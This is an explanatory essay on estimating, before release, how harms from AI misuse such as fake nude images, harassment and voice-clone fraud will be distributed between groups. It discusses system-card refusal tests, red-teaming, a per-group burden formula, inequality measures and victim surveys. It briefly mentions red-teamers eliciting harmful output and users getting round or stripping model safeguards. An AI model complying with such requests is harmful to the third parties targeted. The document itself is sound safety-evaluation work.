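# Measuring the unequal distribution of AI misuse harms before deployment

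## What is being forecast, and why ordinary safety tests miss it

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone else. People have used AI systems to make fake nude pictures of classmates, produce threats and abuse, and clone the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money. Some groups suffer far more of this harm than others, and the victims are often people who have never used the system.

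Before releasing a new model, a developer could try to estimate how much harm of this kind the release will cause and how that harm will be divided between groups, such as women and men or children and adults. The many safety tests developers already run before a release measure how readily a model does harmful things on request. Estimating who would be harmed requires separate evidence.

### The user, the target and the tester

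In an invented example, a university student named Daniel copies a photograph from the social media page of Maya, who is in his seminar. He uploads it to an image editor that runs on a general-purpose AI model, asks it to remove her clothes, and posts the result in a group chat.

Daniel is the user. The company behind the editor holds his email address, the age he typed in, his country and the time of each request. Its monthly figures count him as one active user and his request as one completed edit. Maya is the target, the person the misuse is aimed at. She has no account, so the company's figures contain nothing about her age, her sex or where she lives. Even a very careful breakdown of usage by sex and country would cover only people like Daniel. The company would learn about Maya only if she saw the picture, worked out which product had made it and complained. The *International AI Safety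 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large international group of experts, notes that embarrassment or fear of further harm can keep people from reporting AI-enabled fraud or abuse.

Some months before Daniel's request, a tester sent the model similar ones. Testers, who work for the developer or under contract to it, imitate users like Daniel and record whether the model refuses their requests, but nobody in the test represents Maya.

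The usual terms for the people around an AI system don't cover Maya either, because they describe those who build, deploy or use it, and she does none of these. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes the developer, who builds a model, from the deployer, who puts it into a product, and the user, who interacts with that product. If an insurance company runs a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5, then OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users.

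Hoffmann also sorts incidents by who meant harm. In misuse, only the user means harm. When the developer does too, Hoffmann calls it harm by design. The main civilian example is the "nudify" app, built to turn ordinary photographs into nudes. A forecast for a general-purpose model concerns misuse, but nudify apps complicate it. Bengio and colleagues point out that users who meet a safeguard can sometimes get round it or find an alternative that has none, so Daniel might have made his picture anyway. Hoffmann notes that in such cases an outsider who has only the picture generally cannot tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or used one that its developer designed for the purpose.

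### Which misuses, and who suffers them

Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Harassment and threats include abuse that a user gets a system to write, voice or draw. In one of Hoffmann's cases, from 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful and violent clips in celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' speech synthesiser. Fraud and impersonation involve deceiving people for gain, such as by using a cloned voice on a call to pose as a son in trouble or a chief executive requesting a transfer. These categories overlap. For example, threatening to release a fake nude unless the victim pays falls under more than one.

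Forecasters have good grounds for predicting that most victims of fake intimate images will be female, but much weaker grounds for predicting nearly everything else about who will be harmed. Bengio and colleagues report that this material overwhelmingly targets women and girls, that the vast majority of nudify apps explicitly target women, and that schools have reported pupils using the apps on their mostly female peers. Abusive partners also use sexual deepfakes, again mainly against women. It is much less clear how common these abuses are, though in one survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. For fraud, the same review describes cases ranging from executives who signed away millions to ordinary people who paid an impostor posing as a loved one, but gives no rate for any group. It adds that the victims of bullying with fake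 content are often children. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and experts agree on little about how common AI-enabled extortion is, or how common AI-generated abuse material is in schools.

### How developers test a model before release

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and its developer trains it to refuse some of them. Before release, the developer checks how well that training worked and publishes the results in a safety report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a fairly full account of these checks.

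Anthropic first sends the model single harmful prompts, from 16 policy areas and in seven languages, and counts the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. The remaining share is roughly the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. The two can differ because the grading is deliberately strict, so a reply that discouraged drug use but also gave procedural detail could still count as a failure. Anthropic then sends harmless prompts on the same sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones but be useless. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts over the API, which outside programmers use, and 0.34% on the consumer site claude.ai, where standing instructions from Anthropic accompany every conversation.

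Longer conversations are a harder test than single prompts. Anthropic's policy specialists write a character with aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that character over several turns. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved properly throughout. In child safety tests over the API, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on single prompts and 84% in conversations.

Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs make structured attempts to get harmful output from the system, so that the developer learns of faults before others find them. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's defences against hacking and made more than 6,500 requests. Red-teaming can also provide requests for the scripted tests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took challenging requests for its GPT-6 Astra model partly from human red-teamers and partly from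 real use.

Testing of this kind can change the product, which is the best reason to forecast before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from another field, biological misuse. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, got access on October 26, 2026 and found that an early variant of the model, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of its tests. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. SecureBio sent OpenAI the final report on November 13, and the model went on sale four days later.

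That is a tight schedule, and models follow one another quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and the company announced the successor in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Anyone collecting fresh evidence about victims for each new model would have ten or eleven weeks, and an outside tester may get three.

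### Why one average compliance rate is not enough

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to two models. The figures are invented.

| Kind of request | Number sent | Model A complied with | Model B complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the user's own drug use | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Fake nudes of a real person | 100 | 2 | 38 |
| Scripts for fraud | 500 | 8 | 8 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

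Both models have an overall compliance rate of 5%, but model A fulfils 2% of requests for fake nudes and model B fulfils 38%, so for Maya they are very different products.

Anthropic reports an overall harmless rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 over the API, down from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the previous release. Most of the 1.67-point drop came from prompts about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. With drugs and disordered eating, the person at risk is mostly the one typing, so most of the drop gives no information about the risk to third parties.

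Even when the average failure rate is low, the rate in one area can be much higher. On claude.ai, the harmless rate for Fable 5.1 was 99.53%, which leaves a failure rate of 0.47% averaged over 16 areas. If each area had the same number of prompts, that average would be compatible with a failure rate of 7.5% in one area and none in the other fifteen. I would not guess that the failures are this concentrated, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

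Results for separate topics are better, and Anthropic publishes several. The child safety scores come closest to a result for a group of targets, because those refusals protect children. Anthropic also tested whether the model would help build systems for making or distributing NCII and child abuse material (Claude itself produces only text). Under limited conditions, a few replies gave some technical help. This is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't distinguish between groups of adults who appear in such images.

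Even a perfect breakdown of compliance by target would miss differences in how often users target each group. Suppose a model fulfils 5% of requests for fake nudes, whoever is in the photograph, and users send 10,000 requests about women and 1,000 about men. The model then produces 500 fake nudes of women and 50 of men. A tester who sent equal numbers of prompts about each would have found no difference in compliance. The number of requests about each group depends on users and the society they live in, so testers can't measure it by prompting the model.

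### How this differs from bias testing

Bias testing, an established branch of AI evaluation, does sort its results by group. It checks whether a system treats its own users unequally, for instance by understanding some accents less well, or relies on stereotypes when it answers them. Anthropic ran a standard stereotyping test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, on the model behind Fable 5.1. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". The model scored 100% on ambiguous questions like this one.

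A perfect score on a bias test would not help Maya. Bias tests look for faults in the system and assume that the user is honest, but in misuse the user is malicious. An unprejudiced system that does what every user asks will still produce mostly pictures of women if those are what users want.

Tests that sort by age can mislead in the same way. OpenAI has a separate evaluation for users under 18, meant to set suitable limits for them. But when an adult uploads a photograph of a fifteen-year-old girl, the adult is the user, so adult limits apply.

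The literature tends to treat bias and misuse separately. Hoffmann classifies bias as an AI failure, a form of unintentional harm, and misuse as intentional harm. Bengio and colleagues cover misuse at length, but they dropped bias, which their 2025 edition had included, when they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The unequal spread of deliberate harm could fit under either heading, but it is easily left out of both. Some bias-testing methods still apply to it, especially changing one detail about a person in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

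### Some statistical terms

Prevalence is the share of a population to whom something has happened, ever or within a set period. The 2.2% from the ten-country survey is an estimate of prevalence. Bengio and colleagues also cite a figure that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. That is a share of videos rather than people, so nobody can work out from it how many people the videos depict.

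In an invented survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 30 women and 10 men say someone has made a fake nude of them. The estimated prevalence is 3% among women and 1% among men. A different thousand women would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated from the sample by a method that, over many repeated samples, would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an observed share *p*, the usual approximation of the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 1.9% to 4.1% for the women and 0.4% to 1.6% for the men.

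The rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's, here 3. The rate difference is one rate minus the other, here two percentage points, or 20 people in every thousand. Both are useful because a ratio of 3 could equally describe three cases in a million against one. A ratio based on few cases is also imprecise. With 40 cases in the whole survey, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6.1, so the survey would support the claim that women are at greater risk but not that their risk is exactly triple.

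By the same arithmetic, breaking test results down by group takes many more prompts to keep the same precision. Anthropic reports a margin of error of ±0.73 points for Fable 5.1's overall harmless rate over the API. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so a policy area with a sixteenth of the prompts and a similar rate would have a margin about four times as wide, or about ±3 points. Splitting that area by the target's sex, age and language would widen the margin further.

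A margin of error doesn't help if the sample is the wrong one. A representative sample resembles its population in the respects that matter, and the standard way to get one is to draw at random. The incidents in the first stage of Hoffmann's research were not drawn at random, so in the second stage Hoffmann checked the categories against 200 incidents picked at random from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200. Those 200 can represent the database but not AI incidents in the world at large, because the database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents whatever grabs attention or fits a current debate. Test prompts have a similar limitation. Unless they mirror the requests that users really make, the margin around a compliance rate accounts for chance in the sampling but not for the larger doubt about whether people like Daniel ask for those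 things, in those words, about those people.

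## Define the quantity: expected harm per head in each group

A compliance rate becomes a forecast of harm only when someone combines it with how often people like Daniel make harmful requests, whom the requests concern and what happens to the results. The combined figure is a group's burden, meaning its expected harm per head over a set period, here a year:

burden = attempts × compliance rate × reach × severity weight ÷ number of people in the group

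The forecaster then subtracts the harm that people would have done with other tools if the developer had never released the system.

Risk modellers multiply similar factors to estimate other dangers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter version for cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues count damage in dollars and sort targets by sector, such as finance or health care. The burden formula has the same structure, but the forecaster calculates it for each group of people and divides by the group's size to compare small groups with large ones.

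### The terms of the formula

Attempts are the harmful requests aimed at members of the group during the year. They have to be counted in the same unit as the compliance rate. Suppose Daniel rewords a refused request until he has tried ten times. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, he gets at least one picture with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A forecaster who counted Daniel as a single attempt and applied the 5% rate would underestimate his chance of success by a factor of about eight. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately because AI can raise either, by leading new people to try or by letting the same people try faster.

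Reach is the share of completed outputs that reach or affect the target. A fraud script harms nobody until a fraudster uses it on someone who believes it and pays. Anterola and colleagues handle such chains of events by multiplying the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If targets answer half of all cloned-voice calls, a fifth of those who answer believe the voice, and half of those who believe it send money, reach is 5%. For fake nudes, the forecaster must decide whether a picture Daniel never shows anyone has harmed Maya. People disagree about that, and the answer could change the result severalfold, so the forecast should state which answer it uses.

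The severity weight expresses how bad one completed harm is relative to another.

A forecaster should run the formula for each kind of misuse and add up the results, because multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose a group receives 600 attempts with a reach of one half. Half the attempts are mild (severity 1, compliance 18%) and half are severe (severity 3, compliance 2%). Average compliance is 10% and average severity is 2, which gives 600 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 2 = 60 units of harm. Calculating each kind separately gives 27 + 9 = 36. The averages overstate the harm because the system refuses severe requests more often than mild ones.

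### A worked example

The figures for these two groups are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attempts in a year | 2,000 | 600 |
| Compliance rate | 5% | 10% |
| Reach | 50% | 50% |
| Severity weight | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted harm | 50 | 60 |
| Burden per 100,000 people | 5 | 60 |

Expected harm per head is 12 times as high in group B as in group A, even though users aim fewer than a third as many attempts at group B in total. Group B faces 600 attempts per 100,000 people, three times the 200 in group A. The system complies twice as often when the target is in group B, and each completed harm there counts twice as much. Reach is the same for both groups, so the ratio is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

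The developer directly controls only one of these factors, the compliance rate. If it cut compliance for B to A's 5%, B's burden would still be six times A's. Equalising the burdens through refusals alone would mean cutting compliance for B to about 0.8%, a sixth of A's rate. Equal compliance rates and equal burdens are therefore different goals, and a developer has to say which one it is pursuing.

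### Ratio, difference and share of total harm

The next table shows what happens to three measures of inequality when only the compliance rates change.

| Compliance rates | Burden of A | Burden of B | Ratio | Difference | B's share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 60 | 12 | 55 | 55% |
| Both halved | 2.5 | 30 | 12 | 27.5 | 55% |
| 5% for both | 5 | 30 | 6 | 25 | 38% |
| 100% for both (no refusals) | 100 | 600 | 6 | 500 | 38% |

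A ratio alone is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. Halving both compliance rates prevents half the harm but leaves the ratio at 12. Removing every safeguard improves the ratio from 12 to 6, even though both groups end up far worse off.

The ratio is useful for diagnosis because it splits into factors, so developers can see whether a gap comes from their model's refusals or from users' choice of targets. It also allows comparison between misuses measured in different units, such as money lost and images made. The difference retains the scale of the harm, so it suits decisions about whether to release a model or whether a safeguard is worth adding. Share of total harm is suited to dividing a fixed budget, for instance for staff who handle victims' complaints. In the example, B has 9% of the people and 55% of the harm. But the share depends on group size. If B had only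 10,000 members and the same expected harm per head, its share would fall to 11%, and a budget holder looking only at shares might overlook B even though its members would be in just as much danger.

Public health has used these measures for decades. *Summary Measures of Health Inequality* (Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor, 2022) reviews those included in the World Health Organization's software. One of them, the population attributable fraction, is the proportion by which the overall rate would fall if every group had the rate of a chosen reference group. If B's burden fell to A's, total harm in the example would drop from 110 to 55, so the fraction is 50%. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor advise publishing absolute and relative measures together, alongside each group's figures and the overall average.

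An experiment supports that advice. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students the death rates of two imaginary populations before and after a health programme. In one set of cases the difference fell while the ratio stayed constant, as happens when both compliance rates halve. When students saw only the raw rates, 42.5% of their answers were that inequality had stayed the same. That share rose to 82.5% when they also saw a graph of the ratio, but was 32.5% among those who saw a graph of the difference instead. The sample was small and the diseases were fictional, but the students' answers varied with the graph even though they all saw the same underlying rates.

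Both the relative and the absolute measure depend on the overall level of harm. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, a comparison of maternal and child health across countries, found this dependence in both measures, and found that differences between groups are almost inevitably small where rates are very low. Most misuse harms are probably rare in any one year, so a gap of a few hundredths of a percentage point may still be serious.

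### Severity weights

Giving B a weight of 2 means judging one completed harm to a member of B to be as bad as two to members of A. Some forecasters simply count cases to avoid such judgments, but this is also a judgment, because it sets every weight to 1. In the example, it lowers B's burden to 30 and the ratio to 6. It also changes which group suffers more total harm, from B (60 of 110 units) to A (50 of 80).

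The case against weights is that the available data rarely support them. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, point out that data on AI harms are typically ordinal, meaning they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Expert surveys often produce ratings of this type. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and reported a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 for competition between AI developers and 3.47 for the concentration of power. Ratings like these can't be used directly as weights to multiply by. A forecaster who wants such weights has to ask about trade-offs, such as how many threatening messages would be as bad as one fake nude sent to the victim's employer.

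The question also has to be about a single completed harm, because people may call a problem "severe" when it affects many people or is likely to happen, and the formula already includes both. The scoring guide in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has separate scores for a harm's intensity if it occurs, the number of people it could affect and its plausibility.

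It is harder to decide who should answer. Experts know the range of harms but may never have suffered one. Victims know what the harm did to them, and surveying them can help show whether the effects differ between women and men, but few have experienced several kinds of abuse and can compare them. The general public has a claim to be consulted on social priorities. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, a survey with 440 usable responses, the median answers implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population should count about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth.

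That figure, though, is an equity weight, which measures extra concern for people who are worse off, rather than a severity weight, which measures how bad the harm is. A forecaster may want both but should report them separately, because readers of a combined number could mistake a moral priority for a finding about victims. Equity weights are also sensitive to technical choices. At a fixed level of concern about inequality, *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* derived weights for the most deprived group ranging from 4.79 to 21.69, depending only on how researchers scored people's health.

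A unit that seems neutral can also be biased. *Challenges and Limitations in Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a review of methods in health economics, describes how counting years of healthy life can disadvantage the poor, the elderly and the disabled, because preventing the death of someone in poor health gains fewer healthy years. Weighting fraud by dollars lost has a similar effect. A pensioner who loses her entire savings of $8,000 would count a tenth as much as an investor who loses $80,000 and can afford it.

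A practical approach is to publish the unweighted burdens first and then test how much the weights matter. In the example, B has the higher burden per head at any weight above one sixth, so hardly anyone would dispute that conclusion. But B has more than half of the total harm only if its weight is above about 1.7, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should be. *When the technical is also normative*, a critique of health inequality indices, warns that analysts may pick the measure that best supports their conclusion, and recommends making the value judgments explicit. Fixing the weights before seeing the results would also help.

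### Harm that would have happened anyway

If Daniel would have made the same picture with a nudify app, the new model has added nothing to the harm Maya suffers. To account for this, Murray and colleagues first estimate every term for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI adds. But a world without AI is the wrong comparison for a new model in 2026, because many other AI tools are available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and modify, recommends comparing a release with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do so systematically. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities refers to a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two thresholds specify no comparison.

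The quality of the alternatives depends on the type of misuse. For fake nudes, they are good and have existed for years. Hoffmann dates image generators to around 2017 and links a surge in incidents to the wider availability of nudify apps. For fraud, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that current text models give limited practical help, and that "uncensored" open-weight models give noticeably more than models with safety training. The comparison should include these uncensored models because fraudsters can already download them.

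The subtraction covers only harms that the new system would produce and that the same users would otherwise have caused by other means. If the model refuses Daniel and he uses an app instead, that harm occurs whether or not the developer releases the model, so it cancels out.

Each group needs its own estimate of the harm that other tools would have caused without the release, because those tools may work better against some people than others. Suppose they would have caused 4 of group A's 5 units of harm per 100,000 people and 30 of group B's 60. The release then adds 1 unit for A and 30 for B, and the ratio of B's harm to A's rises from 12 to 30. If other tools would have caused 2.5 of A's units and 57.5 of B's, the release adds 2.5 to each and the ratio is 1. The added harm can be negative if a new model with good safeguards draws users away from a tool that has none. The ratio is then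 meaningless, and only the difference between the groups is usable.

The subtracted figure can seriously understate the harm that similar models cause together. If ten developers release similar models, each can truthfully claim that its model adds little to the harm from the other nine, even when the ten together account for most of it. The comparison also goes out of date as the alternatives change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended for making non-consensual intimate material, and if enforcement removes nudify apps, general-purpose models will account for a larger share of the remaining harm. Users can also strip safeguards from open-weight models after release. A developer should therefore publish the burden both before and after the subtraction. The first figure describes the harm involving its product, and the second describes how much releasing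 the product would change that harm.

### Choosing the groups

Health statisticians most often divide populations by age, sex, education, economic status and place of residence. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor attribute this to the availability of comparable data, and list disability, ethnicity, language, migratory status and race as other divisions that may matter. For misuse, a better reason to separate two groups is that at least one term of the formula probably differs between them. A target's sex and age plausibly affect how often people attempt to make fake nudes of them. A target's language may affect compliance, if the model is worse at recognising abuse written in it. Occupation could matter for harassment, since journalists and politicians are more exposed than most people.

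Intersections, such as young women or disabled migrants, matter because a group's average can hide differences within it. A burden of 45 among women could consist of 80 among the younger half and 10 among the older half. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, and a survey of 2,000 people would have about 50 in each. If 2% of people have suffered the harm, the expected number of cases in each combination is one. Finding no cases among 50 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. And if the forecaster compares the highest of the 40 rates with the lowest, chance alone will produce a large ratio.

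One remedy is to merge groups or combine several years of data. Another is partial pooling, which blends a small group's own result with a prediction from larger ones. Suppose 3 of 50 people with a particular combination of sex, age and ethnicity report the harm, a rate of 6%, while the separate effects of those traits predict 3%. If the forecaster trusts the prediction as much as data from 100 further people, the blended estimate is (3 + 3) ÷ (50 + 100) = 4%. Partial pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it also pulls the estimate for a group that really is exceptional towards the average, so the raw count should appear beside it. Where there is almost no data, the entry should be "unknown" rather than zero, because readers would take a zero to mean that the group is safe.

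The numerator and denominator also have to describe the same group. If researchers judge the ethnicity of people in abusive images by appearance, but take the group's size from a census in which people report their own ethnicity, the estimated harm per head may be wrong even if both counts are accurate. For some groups, such as gay men, many countries have no agreed estimate of the group's size.

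The law limits what data a developer may collect. In the EU, the "special categories" of data with extra protection include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, added by the 2026 regulation, lets providers of AI models process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, not share the data with other parties, and delete them after use. The article creates no duty to look for bias.

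It is unclear how far this permission covers forecasting misuse. Testing whether a model refuses less often when the target belongs to a minority looks like bias detection, but testers can usually use invented people, so the permission would seldom apply. Estimating how often users target that minority is harder to describe as detecting bias in the model. For that estimate, a developer could use published totals from a survey in which an outside body asked people about themselves with their consent, so the developer would not need any individual's ethnicity or sexual orientation.

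### What the PPOu framework covers

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a method for judging how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. The method has three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

At the plausibility stage, testers use mostly red-teaming to find out whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. One success shows that the compliance rate in the burden formula is above zero. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better prompt or an added tool might bring out an ability the testers missed.

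The performance stage covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task. Repeated tests give a compliance rate, and experiments can inform reach. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the machine-written ones only a few percent less often. Many such experiments would be unethical for fraud or sexual abuse. This stage also covers whether the system is more useful than the tools bad actors already have, which bears on the subtraction. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a study in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The study attracted attention from policymakers but had not tested whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine.

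Observed use is what people do with the system, as documented by the developer's monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. This evidence is the framework's main source for the number of attempts, and it can also inform judgments of severity. But before release, a developer has it only for earlier models and rival products, and users may behave differently with a new model. Guesses about misuse have been badly wrong before. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide material such as child sexual abuse images.

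Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the application, actor and frequency of observed use. They do not list the target, and their framework has no step for accounting for a group's size or weighing one group's harm against another's. A forecaster could partly address this by recording the target as a fourth factor and defining malicious purposes more narrowly, so that they assess threats against female journalists and threats against male journalists separately at each of the three stages. Goldstein and Sastry do raise the ethical concern that a developer may be failing to respect the autonomy of the people a model may harm if those people have no part in the decision to release it.

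## Estimate who will be targeted with fake intimate images

Researchers have two main ways to find out who appears in fake intimate images, and the results conflict. In a victim survey, they ask a sample of people what others have done to them. In a content count, they tally who appears in online abusive material or in online requests for it. Almost everyone in the counts of sexual material is a woman. But in the largest international survey of adults, men were more likely than women to report that someone had made a fake sexual image of them.

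The two methods measure different parts of the burden formula. A forum request is an attempt. For Maya to mention her picture in a survey, Daniel must have tried to make it, some tool must have complied, and she must have found out. A survey rate is therefore a proxy for the product of attempts, compliance and reach across all the tools in use at the time.

### A survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries

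The most detailed figures come from *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025). Umbach works at Google, and Henry and Beard work at RMIT University. In mid-2023, the polling firm YouGov ran their online survey in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. YouGov drew at least 1,600 adults per country from its standing panels, with quotas for age, gender and region.

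Some of the national samples still did not match the population, so the researchers weighted the answers. For example, if women over 65 make up 10% of a country but 5% of its sample, each of their answers counts twice. For pooled figures, the researchers also weighted each country by its population. The United States has nearly half the people in the ten countries, so it dominates the pooled results. The pooled rate for any kind of image abuse is 22.6%, while a plain average of the ten national rates is 19.5%. Weighting also reduces precision. The 95% interval around the 22.6% runs from 21.5% to 23.6%, about as wide as a simple random sample of 6,100 people would give.

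Respondents answered questions about five things that someone might have done to them since they turned 18.

| What someone had done | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed or filmed them nude or in a sexual way without permission | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Digitally altered their face or body to make a nude or sexual image | 6.6% | 9.4% |
| Stolen a nude or sexual image from their device or account | 8.2% | 11.3% |
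| Threatened to share such an image | about 13.5% | 15.7% |
| Shared such an image without permission | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| At least one of these | 22.3% | 22.7% |

(For threats against women the paper prints 14.5%, which repeats the figure for all respondents and is probably a misprint. The ratio printed beside it implies about 13.5%.)

Women and men were equally likely to report at least one of the five. Women reported digitally altered images at 0.70 times the men's rate (95% interval 0.59 to 0.84), so chance is unlikely to explain that difference. An earlier study that Umbach and colleagues review also found that men were more likely to report altered images.

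Sexuality and age made more difference than sex. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 38.5% reported at least one kind of abuse, compared with 20.5% of others, and the rates for LGBTQ+ men and women were almost the same. People under 35 reported abuse at about twice the rate of older people. These figures cover all five kinds of abuse, so a forecaster who applies them to fake images is assuming that fake images follow the same pattern.

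The questions covered respondents' whole adult lives. Among those aged 18 to 24, who had been adults for only three or four years on average, 32.7% reported abuse, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 and over, who had been adults for roughly half a century. The burden formula needs the risk over a single year, and unless older people have forgotten a great deal, the age gap in that risk must be much larger than two to one.

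The ratio of women to men who report abuse varies between countries. In South Korea, 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported it, while in Belgium 13.4% of women and 18.4% of men did. The South Korean sample is unusual because 15% of respondents identified as bisexual, compared with 3% to 7% in the other nine countries. Umbach and colleagues suspect that many people declined to take part because the country is conservative, and that this may account for some of the difference between the sexes. Either way, a forecaster should hesitate to apply one country's ratio to another.

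Of those who had suffered abuse, 30.9% told nobody, and another 14.3% told someone they knew but did not report it to the police, a website or a support agency. A developer that estimated harm from complaints would therefore miss at least 45% of these victims, and the people who do complain may differ from those who don't. One Mexican man said he kept quiet so as not to seem weak.

### How the wording moves the estimate

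*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reported that 1.2% of adults knew of someone making deepfake pornography of them. The 2025 paper gives 8.0% for digitally altered sexual images. Both figures come from the same respondents, since both papers describe 16,693 adults whom YouGov surveyed in the same ten countries in mid-2023, with the same median completion time of 18.2 minutes.

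The difference comes from two follow-up questions. Respondents who reported an altered image were then asked whether any of the material was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Of every 1,000 respondents, about 80 reported an altered image and 12 (1.2%) answered yes to both follow-up questions, so the wording changes the estimate by a factor of nearly seven.

Both figures are imperfect for forecasting. The 8.0% includes images made with ordinary photo-editing software and no AI. The 1.2% leaves out still pictures, which are what nudify apps typically produce, so it would leave out Maya even if she knew exactly what Daniel had done. It also leaves out anyone who was unsure whether a video was a deepfake. The share of adults who knew of an AI-made sexual image of themselves in mid-2023 was probably somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

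The 2.2% in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from the same survey, and the report describes it as the share of people who had intimate images generated of them. In the original paper, 2.2% is the share who reported that someone had created, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them, while 1.2% reported that someone had created it. The 1.2%, the 2.2% and the 8.0% all come from one set of interviews, but a forecaster who found them in three publications might mistake them for independent estimates and average them.

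Estimates of how often intimate images are shared without consent vary widely between surveys, from 1.1% to 28.5% in the earlier studies that Umbach and colleagues review. Their own survey found a rate of 14.0% in the United States, while a previous national survey of American adults had found 8.0%, with more women than men affected. Some of that increase may be real, but the two surveys used different questions, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend.

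### Children and teenagers

YouGov interviewed only adults. The main recent source on children is a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. UNICEF's statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 4, 2026) gives the study's first results on AI. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 who used the internet in each of 11 countries, in household surveys designed to be nationally representative. In some countries, one child in 25 said that someone had turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF combined each country's rate with its population and level of internet use to estimate that this had happened to at least 1.2 million children across the 11 countries.

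In the worst-affected countries, one in 25 children (4%) were targeted in a single year, while 1.2% of adults reported deepfake pornography of themselves at any time since they turned 18. The countries, dates and questions differ, so the two figures can't be used to calculate how much more often children are targeted. But they do suggest that a forecast based only on adults would leave out one of the groups at greatest risk.

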